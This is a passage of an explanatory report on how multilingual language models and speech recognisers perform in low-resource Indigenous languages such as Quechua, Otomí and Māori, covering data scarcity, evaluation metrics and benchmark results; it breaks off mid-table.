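# The Performance Gap Between Multilingual AI Models and Low-Resource Indigenous Languages, and What It Means for Equitable Access

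## Indigenous languages, low-resource languages and how models learn a language

Large language models are programs that learn to read and write from very large collections of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Speech recognisers, which are related programs, turn speech into text. Both work well in English, Spanish and dozens of other languages, but much less well, or not at all, in most of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. Many of the languages they handle badly are Indigenous. Even within one country, a model can converse easily in Spanish but fail in Otomí, which people in central Mexico spoke long before Spanish arrived and still speak today.

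### Indigenous, low-resource, endangered, small

An *Indigenous language* is the language of a people who identify as Indigenous, such as the Otomí, the Quechua-speaking peoples of the Andes or the Māori of New Zealand. The term refers to a people and its history, not to how many speakers the language has or how well computers handle it. An *endangered language* is one that fewer and fewer parents pass on to their children. A *small language* has few speakers. A *low-resource language* has little digital text, little transcribed speech or few of the basic tools that language technology depends on, such as keyboards, spell-checkers and machine-readable dictionaries.

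Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. In *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources that exist for each of 8,168 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 computational linguistics papers. They found "low-resource" or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. Basque and Wixárika, an Indigenous language of western Mexico, both carry the label, although their situations have little in common.

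The resources available in a language can be far out of proportion to its number of speakers. The clearest evidence is in *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which compares each language's number of speakers with its number of Wikipedia entries and its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train models.

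| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia entries | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7,000,000 | 24,000 | 0.0006% |
| Guarani | 6,500,000 | 5,000 | 0.0008% |
| Aymara | 1,906,000 | 5,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nahuatl | 1,793,000 | 4,000 | no figure |
| Basque | 750,000 | 448,000 | 0.04% |
| Spanish | 600,600,000 | 1,992,000 | 4.62% |

Quechua has about nine times as many speakers as Basque, but Basque has nearly nineteen times as many Wikipedia entries and more than sixty times the share of the web archive. Basque has roughly 600 Wikipedia entries for every thousand speakers, and Quechua has three or four. Quechua is probably worse off than these figures suggest, because it is a family of varieties whose speakers do not all understand one another, and each variety has only part of the total.

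According to the IDB report, people write about 7.2 million posts a year in Quechua on the social network X, compared with 2.9 million in Basque. But public web archives rarely include social network posts, while they do include encyclopedia articles and news sites. Massoud and Ahmadi attribute the high standing of Basque and Welsh to dedicated work by institutions and communities. Official status alone is not enough, since Quechua has it in both Peru and Bolivia.

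The same mismatch exists well outside the Americas. Tigrinya, a national language of Eritrea that people also speak in northern Ethiopia, is in no danger of disappearing. It has about 10 million speakers but only 0.001% of the pages in a 2026 release of Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the software that sorts pages by language tends to miss text in scripts like that of Tigrinya. Chittagonian, a language of south-eastern Bangladesh with about 13 million speakers, has only one model on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models and datasets. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), the source of that count, found that among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30%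 of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale).

Endangerment is just as poor a guide. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that Irish is endangered yet has substantial digital infrastructure because the Irish state has paid for it. The paper also distinguishes a language's tools from its data. Māori has little text by the standards of large models but a good set of tools, thanks largely to work by Māori organisations. Mongolian has a fair amount of text, but support for its traditional script remains incomplete. Some languages have all four properties, including Muruwari, an Aboriginal language of eastern Australia with almost no fluent speakers left and no sign of digital support.

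Figures from different continents may use the word "indigenous" in different senses. In Africa, writers commonly use "indigenous languages" for any language native to the continent, as opposed to English, French or Portuguese. For example, a workshop series on resources for African Indigenous languages has included work on Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. Only a small share of the people who speak these languages identify as Indigenous in the narrower sense, as the San of southern Africa do. International language counts may use a third meaning. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) draws on figures that treat a language as indigenous if it is native to the country being counted, so English is indigenous to the United Kingdom.

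### Ranking languages by their resources

For several years, the standard measure of how much data a language has was the six-class ranking that Joshi, Santy and colleagues introduced in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), and it remains so. They counted labelled and unlabelled data for about 2,500 languages. For labelled data, meaning datasets to which people have added the right answers, such as translations or transcripts, they used two large catalogues. For unlabelled data, meaning plain text, they used the number of Wikipedia pages. They counted each labelled dataset as one unit whatever its size, assuming that each represents a certain amount of effort.

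Class 5, "the Winners", held seven languages, including English and Spanish. Class 4 held 18, including Russian and Korean, and class 3 held 28. Class 2 held 19, including Zulu and Irish, and class 1 held 222, including Cherokee, Navajo and Greenlandic. The remaining 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, fell into class 0, "the Left-Behinds", for which virtually no data of either kind was found. Class 0 included Popoloca, a distant relative of Otomí. Both are spoken in Mexico, as is Spanish, a class 5 language.

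The ranking is partly out of date. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) note in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, that it predates large language models and that the amount of web text in many languages has changed a great deal since. Basque is in class 4, one step below Spanish, yet some papers still call it low-resource. The order has held up, though. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared the old classes with their own scores, the language from the higher class had the higher score in 96% of pairs. But languages within the same class can differ widely in resources, especially at the bottom. Of the class 0 languages in their comparison, 12% had nothing at all, 41% had only grammars or dictionaries, and 47% had at least one digital resource.

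Zamir and colleagues replaced the classes with four tiers based on how many words of cleaned web text a language has. Up to 5 million words is extremely low, 5 million to 2 billion is low, 2 billion to 100 billion is middling, and more than 100 billion is high. The boundaries reflect what a developer can do with that much text. The researchers place Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, in the lowest tier, where they judge that there is too little text to teach a model the language directly and rely on translation into and out of English instead. Māori and Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, are in the second tier, where further training is feasible.

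Estimates of how many languages have usable support today depend on what counts as usable, but they are close together. Pava and colleagues, adapting a scale from the language catalogue Ethnologue, count 33 languages with the full range of tools up to virtual assistants, and another 95 with several kinds of tool and some speech processing. They list 3,996 languages as having no sign of digital support. Zamir and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough digital text to influence the training of modern models. In the ABAQUS index, which scores languages from 0 to 100 on text, models, tests, translations, grammars and dictionaries, only 2.4% of languages, or about 200, score above 50, and almost three-quarters score below 10. These estimates suggest that between 100 and 200 languages have solid support, out of 7,000 or 8,000 depending on how one counts.

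### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are often parts of words, and the developer has to fix the list of possible tokens before training begins. In the usual method, a program splits a large sample of text into single characters or bytes, then repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often until it reaches a set number of pieces. Common English words occur often enough in the sample to become single tokens, but words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens. In an example from *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), the programming error message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali, though the exact numbers vary between systems. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, so the problem is not confined to small languages.

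The next step is *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody gives the model a grammar or a word list. It learns any spelling, grammar or facts about the world that it does because they help it predict the next token.

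The share of each language in the text therefore matters a great deal. A training set of one trillion tokens with the proportions in the IDB table would hold about 46 billion tokens of Spanish, 400 million of Basque and 6 million of Quechua. Six million tokens is the length of a few dozen novels, or fewer if words are split into several tokens. Developers change these proportions by filtering the text and sometimes giving extra weight to rarer languages, but they cannot create text that nobody has put online this way. Otomí text is divided further because Otomí is a group of varieties without a single agreed spelling, and a model treats two spellings of a word as two words. However, a model uses the same parameters for every language, so training on Spanish can improve its performance in a language with less text, an effect called *cross-lingual transfer*.

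A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To teach it to do so, developers use *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In low-resource languages, these examples are even scarcer than pretraining text. Zamir and colleagues found that most such languages don't have enough of them, and made up the shortfall for Chichewa and Māori by translating examples from larger languages. A general-purpose model may have been pretrained on a few web pages in Otomí but never trained on a question in Otomí followed by a good answer in Otomí. It may then recognise some Otomí in a prompt but still reply in Spanish.

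### How a speech recogniser learns from sound

Speech recognition programs cut recordings into slices a few hundredths of a second long. Many modern recognisers learn in two stages, the first of which needs only *unlabelled audio*, meaning recordings without transcripts. The training program hides short stretches of sound, and the recogniser predicts what belongs in each gap from the sound on either side, often by choosing among several candidates. With enough hours of audio, it learns which differences in sound matter and which sounds tend to follow which, but not how they are written. This stage can combine recordings in many languages, and a language with few recordings benefits from the sounds it shares with others.

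The second stage needs *transcribed audio*, which is recordings paired with the correct text. For each slice of sound, the recogniser assigns probabilities to letters or other written units, and training adjusts it until the correct transcript becomes the most probable one. This is a form of fine-tuning, and it takes the most human work because someone who knows the language well has to transcribe the recordings. Some recognisers skip the first stage and learn from transcribed audio alone, which favours languages with large stocks of subtitles and captions. Either way, the language needs a written form that transcribers can apply consistently, which some communities have not settled on and others do not want.

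Speech is important for Indigenous languages, even though little of it has been recorded. Lucas and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that one in four people who speak an Indigenous language cannot read or write. A text-only chatbot is of little use to them in any language.

### Coverage and competence

A developer who has gone through these steps with text or recordings from 300 languages can truthfully publish a list of 300 languages, whether the data for a given language came to six million tokens or six billion. Such a list records *coverage*, meaning that a language appears in a model's training data or among the languages the developer says it supports. Roy and Roy write, "Multilingual training coverage does not guarantee multilingual competence." *Competence* is what the model can do in the language, and only tests in that language can establish it.

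Massoud and Ahmadi's index counts the languages that models cover separately from those that benchmarks test. The eleven multilingual models they examined together cover 29% of the world's languages, or roughly 2,400. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks in the index, the standard sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. For the great majority of languages that some model covers, these benchmarks therefore can't show whether the model works. The index leaves out tests built for a single language family or region, including several for languages of the Americas, so the number of languages with some test is higher than 210 but still far below 2,400.

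## What near-zero performance means and how it is measured

Researchers often describe the lowest test results as "near zero", which can mean a score no better than guessing, output unrelated to the right answer, or a score of exactly zero. Each meaning supports a different conclusion about what a model can do.

### Three meanings of "near zero"

*Chance level* is the score a model would earn by guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. In AmericasNLI, a test in Indigenous languages of the Americas, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so chance level is about 33%. A score of 35% on this test is hardly evidence of any ability. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026), a survey of how researchers test models in low-resource languages, cites near-chance results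 on AmericasNLI for most of the test's languages.

A simple correction for guessing is (score − chance) / (100 − chance). On a four-option test it turns 40% into 20%, because a model that could answer one question in five and guessed the rest would score 40% on average. Short tests need extra caution because pure guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 17 to 33 right answers about 95% of the time.

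Translation and transcription tasks have no answer options to guess from, so near-zero performance on them means output with no meaningful relation to the right answer, such as fluent text about something else or strings of invented words. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project on translation for 1,600 languages, tested models on translating Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages. Beyond the best 300 to 400 languages, the comparison models did no better than "near-random-level". They still scored above zero in the remaining languages because the usual measures give some credit to almost any text.

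A literal zero can mislead in the opposite direction, since one common translation measure, BLEU, can give zero to output that is mostly right.

### Four measures and a worked example

Most automatic scoring compares a model's output with a *reference*, a correct version that a person has written. For speech, a program lines up the transcript with the reference using the fewest possible edits. It counts the substitutions (*S*, a wrong word), deletions (*D*, a missing word) and insertions (*I*, an extra word), and divides by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

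WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

This is the *word error rate*. The *character error rate* (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters, usually including spaces. Lower is better for both.

For translation, *chrF* measures overlap in short runs of characters. The program cuts the output and the reference into every run of one character, two characters and so on up to six. *P* is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. *R* is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output, averaged in the same way. The score combines them:

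chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

The usual setting is β = 2, according to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page from the translation company Language Weaver. This gives *R* more weight than *P*, so leaving out text lowers the score more than adding extra text. Some papers instead report chrF++, which also counts single words and word pairs. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) prefers chrF++ because it takes word order into account. chrF and chrF++ scores are not interchangeable.

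*BLEU* is older and works on whole words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, defined *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference. No sequence earns credit more often than it appears there, so a system cannot score well by repeating "the". The formula multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root:

BLEU = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

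*BP*, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output. The penalty stops a system from scoring well by writing only the few words that are likely to be correct.

The CER and WER of the same transcript can differ widely. In *Omnilingual ASR*, a Meta speech recognition project, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser without German and then tested it on German speech. It transcribed *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas komt als nekstes*. The reference has 22 characters, counting spaces, and the transcript has five errors: *v* for *w*, a missing *m*, *e* for *ä*, *k* for *c* and a missing *h*. The CER is therefore 5/22, or 23%. Three of the four words contain an error, so the WER is 75%. Yet the transcript follows the sounds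 closely, and a German speaker who read it aloud would understand it.

The table also gives the same line's scores on the two translation measures, as if it were a translation, and includes an unrelated English sentence for comparison. The chrF scores are calculated without spaces, as in the standard software.

| Measure | *vas komt als nekstes* | *the lake is cold* |
|---|---|---|
| CER (lower is better) | 23% | 77% |
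| WER (lower is better) | 75% | 100% |
| chrF (higher is better) | 44 | 8 |
| BLEU (higher is better) | 0 | 0 |

The English sentence has a chrF of 8 because it shares nine single letters, but no pairs of letters, with the German one. In longer texts, pairs and triples also match by chance, which raises the baseline score for unrelated text. This baseline also depends on the alphabet and on how many names and loanwords the two texts share. A chrF of 15 therefore means little until someone has measured the baseline, for instance by scoring each output against the reference for a different sentence.

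BLEU is zero in both columns because neither line has a two-word sequence in common with the reference, and a zero in any of the four shares makes their product zero. Many programs now add a small correction to avoid this. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, but tests in Indigenous languages can be small and have short sentences. In the test set for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Brazilian Amazon, the average sentence has fewer than five words, so most sentences contain at most two four-word sequences. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025), which used this test set, scored translations with chrF, a common choice for such languages.

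BLEU also gives a perfect score only to a translation that exactly matches a reference. In the original experiments, a human translator scored about 35 out of 100 against four references and 26 against two, so a BLEU of 20 does not mean that a fifth of the translation is right.

Word error rate (WER) has no upper limit, because extra words count as errors but do not add to *N*. *BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) tested Irish on four versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which does not list Irish among its languages. All four had a WER above 100%, the score a recogniser would get by writing nothing. The worst reached 587.6%. For every 100 words spoken, it got 91 wrong, missed 5 and added 491. Its output was fluent English unrelated to the recording.

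### Scores that are too high or too low

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the answers in training. For many languages the Bible is the longest text available in translation, so it often supplies both the training data and the test. Developers can hold some verses back, but a model may have been trained on the same verses in another copy and memorised them. Researchers have similar worries about FLORES, a standard translation test drawn from Wikipedia, which is also a common source of training text. Even without memorisation, a good score on Bible verses is little evidence that a model can translate a conversation at a clinic.

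Speech tests can overstate a system's accuracy in the same way. Microsoft's commercial recogniser had a WER for Irish of 22.2% on Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and 57.5% on FLEURS, a multilingual set of FLORES sentences read aloud. Some models that volunteers had fine-tuned on Common Voice did 33 to 43 points worse on FLEURS. Raj and Conway therefore require at least two test sets.

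Many multilingual tests consist of machine-translated English questions. Bad translations can lower scores by making questions unintelligible even to a model that is competent in the language. They can also raise scores, because a translation that keeps English word order is easier for a model trained mostly on English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of tests in Icelandic, advises against unchecked machine-translated questions and recommends material written by native speakers.

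Even well-translated questions may test something other than language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared six open-weight models on a translated mathematics contest and on an English one. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical order. Most wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, not from misreading the question. The languages tested were mostly large ones, which the models understood well. In Otomí, failure to understand the question would matter more, and a single score would not separate it from faulty reasoning.

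Spelling variation mostly makes a recogniser's score worse than its actual performance. If a language has several accepted spellings and the reference uses one, the program counts the others as errors. Writers of the Kenyan languages Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin divide words inconsistently. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) notes that these differences can make up most of the character errors even when the recogniser has picked up the sounds, so it also reports a character error rate (CER) with spaces removed. Scoring programs usually try to remove such differences before counting, but careless clean-up can hide real errors. For example, some standard clean-up steps delete accents, which makes the Irish words *fear* ("man") and *féar* ("grass") identical.

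Long words inflate the word error rate (WER). The Quechua word *wasiykunapi* means "in my houses": *wasi* is "house", *-y* is "my", *-kuna* marks the plural and *-pi* is "in". If a speech recogniser writes *wasiykunapa*, "of my houses", it gets one letter in eleven wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 9%. But the WER is 100%, because the only word is wrong. The same mistake in English would get one word in three wrong, for a WER of 33%. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) argues for comparing languages by CER, which reduces this distortion.

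A model may also answer in the wrong language. Many newer translation measures compare meaning, so they can give a faithful Spanish translation a good score even when the task was to translate into Nahuatl. Alastruey and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to produce the wrong language, and they used a language-identification program to adjust all their scores except chrF++. The equivalent mistake in speech recognition is writing the right sounds in the wrong script, which makes almost every character count as an error.

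Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another. Marivate warns that in low-resource languages the judge is likely to have the same gaps in its training data as the model it grades. Marivate does not measure this, but the argument is plausible, because a model that lacks competence in a language has little basis for telling a good sentence from an imitation of one. None of the automatic measures that Alastruey and colleagues used could adequately assess whether translations into rarely written languages were grammatical or natural, so they needed people who speak the languages to judge this.

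### Testing without a reference text

*Round-trip translation* tests a model when nobody has written a correct translation to compare against. The model translates an English passage into a language such as Otomí, then translates the result back into English without seeing the original. A judge compares the two English passages, and any loss of meaning counts against the model. The judge does not need to know Otomí, so the test does not rely on AI judges that are weak in the language. Testers can also use any new English passage, which makes memorisation less likely.

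An old objection to round-trip translation is that a good final text can hide a bad intermediate one. Early translation programs often copied words they did not know, so an English word could pass unchanged through the supposed Otomí version and back into English. A modern language model could instead produce broken Otomí and then guess the intended meaning when translating it back. Skorobogat and colleagues, who built a test on this method, reply that current models do not do this when told to translate faithfully. When the intermediate text contained awkward phrasing, the models reproduced it in the return translation instead of smoothing it over.

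That reply is stronger for widely spoken languages, which their test mainly covers, than for Otomí. A model that produced Spanish instead of Otomí in the middle step would do very well on round-trip translation, and a model that consistently invented Otomí words might be able to translate them back. A poor round-trip result is therefore better evidence than a good one, though it doesn't show whether the error occurred in translating into Otomí or back out of it. A good result needs at least a check that the middle text is in Otomí and a review of a sample by someone who speaks the language.

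### Who writes the tests

Few Indigenous languages have any benchmark. Marivate estimates that fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas have one. The main shortage is of people who can judge free text, which takes deep knowledge of the language and its culture. These people are often unpaid, and many projects need them at once.

*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how a community wrote its own test. The team works at Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand that also builds speech recognisers. They began by marking the Māori parts of FLORES and FLEURS as they would a student's work. The text mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. It described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight,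 and contained grammar mistakes typical of learners and misplaced macrons, the marks that show long vowels. FLEURS appeared to have only four Māori speakers, two with poor pronunciation, and some of them misread their sentences.

The station's own test, Te Taumata, uses recordings from its archive, mostly interviews and conversation. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript. The most important part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, second-language learners, people who switch between Māori and English, and New Zealand English.

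| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The WER of the station's recogniser fell from 27% in its first version to 10%. As it got better on the elders' speech, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed Māori and English. The team accepted this because its main aim is to restore the native sound. The recogniser also got steadily worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that it was getting worse overall.

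Duncan and colleagues suggest that FLEURS lacks the kind of speech they were training for. Another possible reason is that the recogniser was adapting to conversation and losing accuracy on sentences read aloud. The results do not distinguish between the two explanations, but in either case the measured progress depended on the choice of test.

Te Taumata leans towards the Māori of the far north, and men provide most of its bilingual speech. The station keeps the test private to protect the community's control over its language, so outsiders cannot check the 10% figure without the station's help. The test also comes from the same archive as much of the station's training data, which probably favours its recogniser over competitors.

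Even so, its results make other figures for Māori harder to take at face value. In *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice software, advertises a WER of 3.1% on FLEURS. That is far below 10%, but it comes from a handful of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences, while Te Hiku Media's figure comes from 37 people who were mostly talking rather than reading. The two figures therefore don't show which system would better transcribe an interview with an elder.

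## Recognising, understanding and producing a language: results from text models

A speech recogniser such as Te Hiku Media's performs one task, but a chatbot that receives a message in Quechua has to recognise the language, understand the message and write a reply in Quechua. Each step is harder than the one before. Many models manage an early step in an Indigenous language and fail at the next, so a good result on one step is weak evidence about the others.

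### Naming the language

*Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of the early steps. It uses sentences in 13 Indigenous languages, most of them from Peru or Mexico. They range from Chatino, in southern Mexico, with about 5,000 speakers, to Quechua, with over 7 million. The paper reports results for eight models from 2024 and early 2025. Three are large: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The other five are small open-weight models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

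In the identification test, models had to name the language of a given sentence. The test used 459 sentences in each language, including Spanish as a comparison. The easiest version gave four options, three of them widely spoken languages such as English or French, while the hardest gave no options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the large models and one of the smallest.

| Version of the test | Guessing | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-3B |
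|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, one Indigenous | 25 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Four options, wrong ones also Indigenous | 25 | 81 | 78 | 68 | 41 |
| All 14 languages as options | 7 | 63 | 65 | 45 | 24 |
| No options | 0 | 45 | 48 | 46 | 16 |

Scores varied sharply between languages, which the averages in the last row don't show. The large models correctly identified Quechua, Guarani and Nahuatl 97 to 100% of the time. All eight models scored 0% for Bribri, an Indigenous language of Costa Rica, and none got above 1% for Chatino or Otomí. Only a few languages fell in between, such as Asháninka, from the Peruvian Amazon, which DeepSeek-V3 identified 52% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

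The version without options gives no credit to a model that places Bribri in the right language family but cannot name it. This strictness does not explain the zero, because even when GPT-4.1 could choose from the 14 names, it labelled 79% of the Bribri sentences as Otomí, an unrelated language. For Rarámuri, from northern Mexico, it got 5% right, slightly worse than guessing, and spread its wrong answers over Wixárika, Bribri and several others. It could tell that these sentences were not Spanish or English, but not much more.

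Vasselli and colleagues then tried few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples in the model's input. They added one to four labelled sentences per language to the 14-option version, so the longest prompts held 56 examples. GPT-4.1 improved a great deal in some languages and little in others:

| Language | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixárika | 37% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
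| Chatino | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bribri | 9% | 24% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Asháninka | 29% | 68% | 72% | 62% | 59% |
| Rarámuri | 5% | 12% | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The jump for Bribri, from 9% to 72%, shows that GPT-4.1 could use four examples of a language to sort further sentences, which is useful for collecting text. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 knew any Bribri, because a person who had never heard of the language could do the same by matching a new sentence's spelling and common short words against the examples. The smallest models gained almost nothing from the examples.

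### The Wikipedia pattern

The five languages that the models named most reliably were Quechua, Guarani, Aymara, Nahuatl and Wayuunaiki, the language of the Wayuu people of Colombia and Venezuela. They are also the only five of the 13 with their own edition of Wikipedia. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that this helps because a Wikipedia edition carries the language's name or code in its page addresses and metadata, so a model is repeatedly trained on the label together with text in that language. The size of the edition seems to matter less than one might expect. In January 2026 the Wayuunaiki edition had 695 articles, against 24,000 in Quechua, yet GPT-4.1 named Wayuunaiki 92% of the time and Gemini 97%.

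The pattern doesn't prove that Wikipedia is the cause. Languages with an edition also tend to have more speakers and more text elsewhere online, and the researchers say that having an edition may only be a sign of that wider presence. Thirteen languages are too few to separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the Wikipedia text of a single language. Even if Wikipedia is the cause, it explains only why a model can name a language, and Wayuunaiki shows that a model that can name a language may be able to do little else with it.

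### Working out what a sentence means

To test understanding, Vasselli and colleagues removed one word from a Spanish sentence and asked the model to choose the missing word from four options. They asked each question twice, once with the Spanish sentence alone and once with its translation into an Indigenous language beside it. One Spanish sentence says that an organisation has "20 ___ per day", and the options are calories, books, volunteers and dollars. The Spanish alone isn't enough to determine the answer, but the Guarani version mentions 20 people who work unpaid, so a model that can read it should pick volunteers. The researchers removed questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could answer from the Spanish alone, which left 5,529.

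The measure is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the Indigenous sentence is present. The table shows this gain next to each model's score for naming the language without being given options.

| Language | GPT-4.1: named | GPT-4.1: gain | DeepSeek-V3: named | DeepSeek-V3: gain | Gemini 2.0: named | Gemini 2.0: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 97% | 34 | 100% | 36 | 100% | 45 |
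| Guarani | 100% | 40 | 100% | 23 | 100% | 42 |
| Nahuatl | 99% | 26 | 99% | 29 | 99% | 39 |
| Aymara | 99% | 22 | 95% | 3 | 100% | 31 |
| Wayuunaiki | 92% | 0 | 58% | 0 | 97% | 9 |
| Awajún | 0% | 10 | 40% | 11 | 20% | 12 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 13% | 8 | 1% | 11 | 5% | 11 |
| Otomí | 1% | 7 | 0% | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Wixárika | 9% | 5 | 0% | 6 | 7% | 7 |
| Bribri | 0% | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% | 4 |
| Asháninka | 9% | 4 | 52% | 3 | 42% | 1 |
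| Chatino | 0% | 8 | 1% | −1 | 0% | 3 |
| Rarámuri | 5% | 0 | 5% | 3 | 7% | −1 |

Gains of five points or less could be due to chance, as could the eight-point gain for Chatino. The clearest cases of recognising a language without understanding it are Wayuunaiki and Aymara. GPT-4.1 could nearly always identify Wayuunaiki but gained nothing from it, and DeepSeek-V3 identified the language of 95% of the Aymara sentences but gained only three points.

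Awajún, from the Peruvian Amazon, does not fit the expected order. GPT-4.1 never identified the language, yet the Awajún sentences raised the model's score by ten points, a gain too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that a sentence in an unfamiliar language can still contain a Spanish loanword, place name or number that rules out some options. If so, part of every gain in the lower half of the table comes from such clues, and gains of around ten points are poor evidence that a model can read the language. The gains of 20 to 45 points for Quechua, Guarani, Nahuatl and Aymara are much harder to explain that way.

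The last test was on grammar. Models had to choose, for example, the tense of a Nahuatl or Bribri sentence or the person of its verb. Guessing would score 27% in Nahuatl and 22% in Bribri. In Nahuatl, Gemini scored 66%, DeepSeek-V3 60% and GPT-4.1 55%. Corrected for guessing, Gemini's score is 53%, so it seems it could answer about half of the questions without guessing. The best Bribri score was 29%, or 9% after the correction. The small models scored 25 to 31% in Nahuatl, close to guessing, although three of the four could identify Nahuatl at least 85% of the time.

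These models are now old. *M-GATE*, which includes Quechua and Guarani, found that the penalty for low-resource languages in translation narrowed with successive releases up to mid-2026, but a gap in understanding remains. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared how well models worked with evidence in English and in 16 other languages, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by the words it shared with the correct one. The gap generally widened as a language's resources shrank. It held up under other scoring methods, in repeated runs and on a second collection of texts, and human raters noticed it too. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score of the models compared, 0.489, and the largest drop between English and the other languages. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English but dropped less. A buyer who picked a model on its English results could end up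 with the one whose score drops most in other languages.

### Answering in the language

The IDB study by Lucas and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test, which requires very little output. The team tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3) on three kinds of task: writing an article, writing an email, and summarising or discussing a text. They phrased each task both as a short request, like one from an ordinary user, and as a detailed request, like one from an expert. The prompts were in seven Indigenous languages, with Catalan and Basque for comparison.

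The report classed 54% of the answers as "apparently correct". In 35% of cases the model answered in another language, and in 11% it mixed languages or kept repeating the same words. These figures add up to 100%, so "apparently correct" seems to mean little more than that the model replied in the language of the question. The apparently correct replies were only a fifth to a quarter as long as replies to the same request in Spanish.

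The graders also scored the answers from 0 to 10, with Spanish fixed at 10, on expression (grammar, fluency and coherence), execution (whether the model understood and completed the task) and culture (whether the answer fitted the speakers' culture and the expected tone).

| | Quechua | Nahuatl | Aymara | Guarani | K'iche' | Basque | Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 4.53 | 3.70 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 0.42 | 7.58 | 8.62 |
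| Execution | 4.48 | 3.77 | 2.48 | 2.88 | 0.43 | 6.03 | 8.02 |
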